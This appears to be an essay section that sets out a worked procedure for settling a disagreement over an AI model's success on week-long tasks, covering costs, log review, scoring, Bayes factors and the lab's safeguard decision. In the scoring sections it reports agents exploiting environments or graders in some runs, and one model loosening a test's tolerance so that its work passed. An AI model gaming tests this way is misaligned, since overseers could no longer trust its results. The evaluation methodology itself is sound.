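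On 22 January each team seals two predictions: a single success rate and a range within which it considers every rate equally likely. The proponents predict 60%, with a range of 45% to 75%, and the sceptics predict 25%, with a range of 10% to 40%.

### Running the tasks and keeping the logs

Li and colleagues spent $30,581 running GPT-6 Astra on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit, or about $397 a task. At the same hourly rate, 40 runs of 24 hours would cost about $127,000. This estimate is probably too high, because many runs would end early. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so the whole test would cost less than one researcher spends in six days at that rate.

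Staff time would probably cost more. Building two set-ups takes 160 hours, scoring each task twice at four hours per scoring takes 320, three days of work by five analysts takes 120, and two people working for the arbiter throughout take 560. At $150 an hour, these 1,160 hours cost $174,000.

The model gets one attempt at each task. METR (2026) typically runs a model eight times on each task, which would raise the computing bill to about $1 million. If the lab can afford only 40 runs, 40 different tasks with one attempt each are better than five tasks with eight attempts each, because the score depends less on which tasks the arbiter draws.

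Nobody could read all the logs. In *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), attempts at very long software tasks used an average of 27.2 million tokens. Forty such attempts would use about 1.1 billion, though much of that is probably text the model reads repeatedly.

Pilditch and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, built Transect for this problem. The tool divides a run into phases using a list of labels fixed beforehand, and links each label to the part of the log it came from. It also records which models assigned the labels and how much they agreed. The run that produced the research paper contained about 13 million tokens and 79 handovers to sub-agents, which generated 89% of the text. Transect showed that most of the effort went into operations and writing, and it found little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. The labels can be wrong even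 when several models agree, so the arbiter's scorers use the labels to find which passages to read.

### Scoring, and the first answer

Two engineers from neither team score each task independently, and a third settles any differences. Their scoring lists contain only essential requirements. If the lists included every detail a manager might correct, the model could fail all 40 tasks, and the test wouldn't show which prediction was right. Hong and colleagues had a similar result when they found no piece of work acceptable as it stood.

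The scorers also check for cheating and count any pass that depends on it as a failure. Desai and colleagues found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs, which would mean five or six runs out of 40.

The scorers pass 18 of the 40 tasks. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable this result is under one prediction than under the other, is

(0.60/0.25)^18 × (0.40/0.75)^22 ≈ 6.9

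in favour of the proponents. Each pass multiplies the factor by 2.4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.533. Changing one pass to a failure therefore divides it by 4.5. With 17 passes it would be 1.5 for the proponents, and with 16 it would be 2.9 for the sceptics.

### Two borderline tasks

Two of the 18 passes are doubtful. In one run, the program crashed while saving the final version, but a version saved an hour earlier meets every requirement. In the other, the model loosened a test's tolerance and left a comment explaining why. Engineers would have disagreed about whether that change was acceptable or cheating.

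The proponents win if both tasks pass, and the sceptics win if both fail. The arbiter's scorers passed both in good faith, but a lab that relied on them alone would never have known how much the result depended on those two decisions.

The arbiter gives the logs to five analysts who work separately and don't know what either team predicted or how many passes it needs. Two count 18 passes, one counts 17 and two count 16. The non-standard error, the spread that comes from the analysts' choices, is two tasks, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

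Differences of this size occur in practice. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of Li and colleagues' tasks when a pass required 95% of full marks, and 42.9% when a pass required full marks. In a test with 40 tasks, that gap would be about two tasks.

Outside analysts have also found patterns in METR's data that a single headline figure would hide. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizon estimates were less reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

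When more than a couple of choices are disputed, the arbiter needs a way to find the ones that most affect the result. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) compares analyses that differ in only one choice and measures how far their results spread. It repeats this for every combination of the other choices, then takes the average spread, or the largest if the worst case matters most. In this dispute, the crash rule and the rule on edited tests would each move the count by one task.

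Many researchers instead fit a formula that predicts the result from the choices, but Rewolinski and colleagues show that such formulas often fit badly. They also cite Saltelli and colleagues, who reanalyzed the immigration study and traced most of the variation to interactions between choices. Researchers can now also preregister a whole set of analyses, so the teams could have listed theirs before the first run.

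### What the factor leaves out

The factor compares only the two predictions, and the model's score of 45% fits neither well. If the true success rate were 60%, the model would pass 18 tasks or fewer only about 4% of the time. If it were 25%, the model would pass 18 or more about 0.5% of the time. A prediction of 45% would have beaten the proponents' prediction by a factor of 6.2 and the sceptics' by a factor of 43.

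More tasks wouldn't fix this. If the model passed 180 of 400 tasks, the factor in favour of the proponents would be about 240 million, even though their prediction of 240 passes would plainly be wrong.

The sealed ranges give a better answer. For each team, the arbiter calculates the probability of the result at every success rate in the team's range and averages those probabilities. The ratio of the two averages is the new Bayes factor.

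| Tasks passed | Factor from the single predictions | Factor from the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 60 for the sceptics | 6.8 for the sceptics |
| 16 | 2.9 for the sceptics | 1.8 for the sceptics |
| 17 | 1.5 for the proponents | 1.1 for the proponents |
| 18 | 6.9 for the proponents | 2.0 for the proponents |
| 20 | 139 for the proponents | 7.7 for the proponents |

Rescoring a task now roughly halves the factor instead of dividing it by 4.5. The two doubtful tasks still change which side is ahead, but neither lead is large enough to matter.

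The ranges can also be compared with the prediction of somebody who has no opinion and considers every pass rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. That person would have given exactly 18 passes a probability of 2.4%. The probability was 4.1% under the proponents' range and 2.0% under the sceptics', so the sceptics did slightly worse than somebody with no opinion.

The teams had agreed to declare a winner only if the factor from the ranges reached 10. The proponents therefore win with 21 or more passes and the sceptics with 13 or fewer, while 14 to 20 passes is unclear. The test would still usually produce a winner if one team were right. It would favour the proponents 87% of the time if the true rate were 60%, and the sceptics 90% of the time if it were 25%. If the true rate were 45%, neither team would be right, and the result would appropriately be unclear 71% of the time.

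### One more study for each side

The sceptics suspect that the model passed mainly because the tasks came with clear instructions. They ask for 20 more tasks from teams whose requirements were partly unwritten, with people judging the work as a whole. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives them some support, noting that agents do substantially worse when people score their work holistically than when an algorithm does. The sceptics predict that the model will pass 5% to 25% of the new tasks, and the proponents predict 30% to 60%. The model passes three of the 20, or 15%.

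The proponents argue that a model that nearly finishes a task can still save an engineer days. They copy the design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people worked on the same task for eight hours with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The lab's version randomly assigns 12 engineers to the new model or its predecessor and finds a speed-up of 1.6 times.

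The proponents' study can't support their claim about unaided work, and both it and METR's pilot used only one task. But the proponents' study takes each person one day, and its result is useful to the lab.

The joint report says that the model finishes between 30% and 60% of well-specified week-long tasks unaided, and far fewer when the requirements are partly unwritten. It gives the count with and without the two doubtful tasks. Each team then has two pages of its own. The proponents write that the model failed the second set because it had no chance to ask questions. The sceptics write that it didn't notice what was missing. They agree that they could separate these explanations by repeating the tasks and letting the model send three questions to the person who set them.

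### What the lab does with an unclear result

The report doesn't say whether to add safeguards, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. On 11 January the lab's leaders wrote down their estimates. Releasing a model above the threshold without the safeguards would do harm worth $50 million on average, and adding them needlessly would cost $10 million. If *p* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the lab should add them when

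*p* × 50 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

which means whenever *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%.

The threshold is a true success rate of 40%. If every rate is equally likely at the start, the probability that the model is above the threshold is 75% after 18 passes, 64% after 17 and 52% after 16. Starting from an even mixture of the two teams' ranges gives 67%, 52% and 36%. All six probabilities are well above 17%, so the lab adds the safeguards and doesn't need to settle the two doubtful tasks first.

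The lab's decision can also go against the scientific verdict. With 13 passes, the sceptics would have won, but the lab would still add the safeguards, because someone who started out thinking every pass rate was equally likely would still give an 18% probability that the model was above the threshold.

The estimates of harm are the weakest part of this calculation, because nobody can reliably estimate how much harm a rare disaster would do. But only the ratio between the harms of the two mistakes affects the answer. If the leaders considered the mistakes equally harmful, the cut-off would be 50%, and the two doubtful tasks might decide the answer. The teams can argue about the ratio before the test, when they don't yet know which answer the ratio will support.

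The page signed on 11 January therefore includes a rule for unclear results. If the count is between 14 and 20, or if the analysts' counts fall on opposite sides of either limit, the lab adds the safeguards and repeats the test with 40 new tasks within 60 days. An executive can overrule this but has to give written reasons, which the arbiter publishes with the report.

A different decision needs its own cut-off. METR warns that a 50% time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand all shorter tasks to the model, because some are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. In this dispute, 18 passes lead the lab to add safeguards, but they would also be a good reason not to let the model do week-long jobs unsupervised.

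### When a bet, a forecast or a debate is enough

Most disagreements aren't worth seven weeks and $300,000. A bet takes almost no time or money to set up, and it is enough when events will settle the question anyway and nobody needs to know why. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a bet about autonomous vehicles that Lee made with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010. Lee won when it came due in 2026, and the two discussed it on a podcast. A lab can't wait 16 years, and a bet is a poor way to settle a close result. If the two teams had bet on whether the model would pass at least 17 tasks, the two doubtful tasks would have decided who won.

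Forecasts are better when a lab wants to know whose judgement to trust across many questions. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower scores are better. If each team had forecast its single rate for every task, the proponents would have scored 0.27 and the sceptics 0.29. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either team. Over a year of such questions, the lab could learn who is usually right without running a joint experiment, as long as both sides accept how it scores the outcomes.

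A moderated debate is useful when people don't yet know exactly where they disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected. They mainly disagreed about how likely AI is to improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil traced the gap to one question, whether better AI models can keep speeding up research for long without more computing power.

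For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions are more useful than the 2029 forecast because, if we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, the arrival of the AI in that forecast before 2029 would favour him by a factor of 2.5, and its absence would favour Erdil by a factor of only 1.6. The question about computing power would be a better starting point for a joint experiment, since a lab could give AI researchers a fixed amount of computing power and measure how long their progress keeps accelerating.

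| Method | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| Bet | A clear public event will settle the question, and nobody has to act before then |
| Forecasts | The lab wants a record of whose judgement is good, and both sides accept the scoring |
| Moderated debate | The sides need to find their real disagreement, or no test is possible yet |
| Full procedure | An expensive decision depends on the answer, and neither side trusts a test designed by the other |
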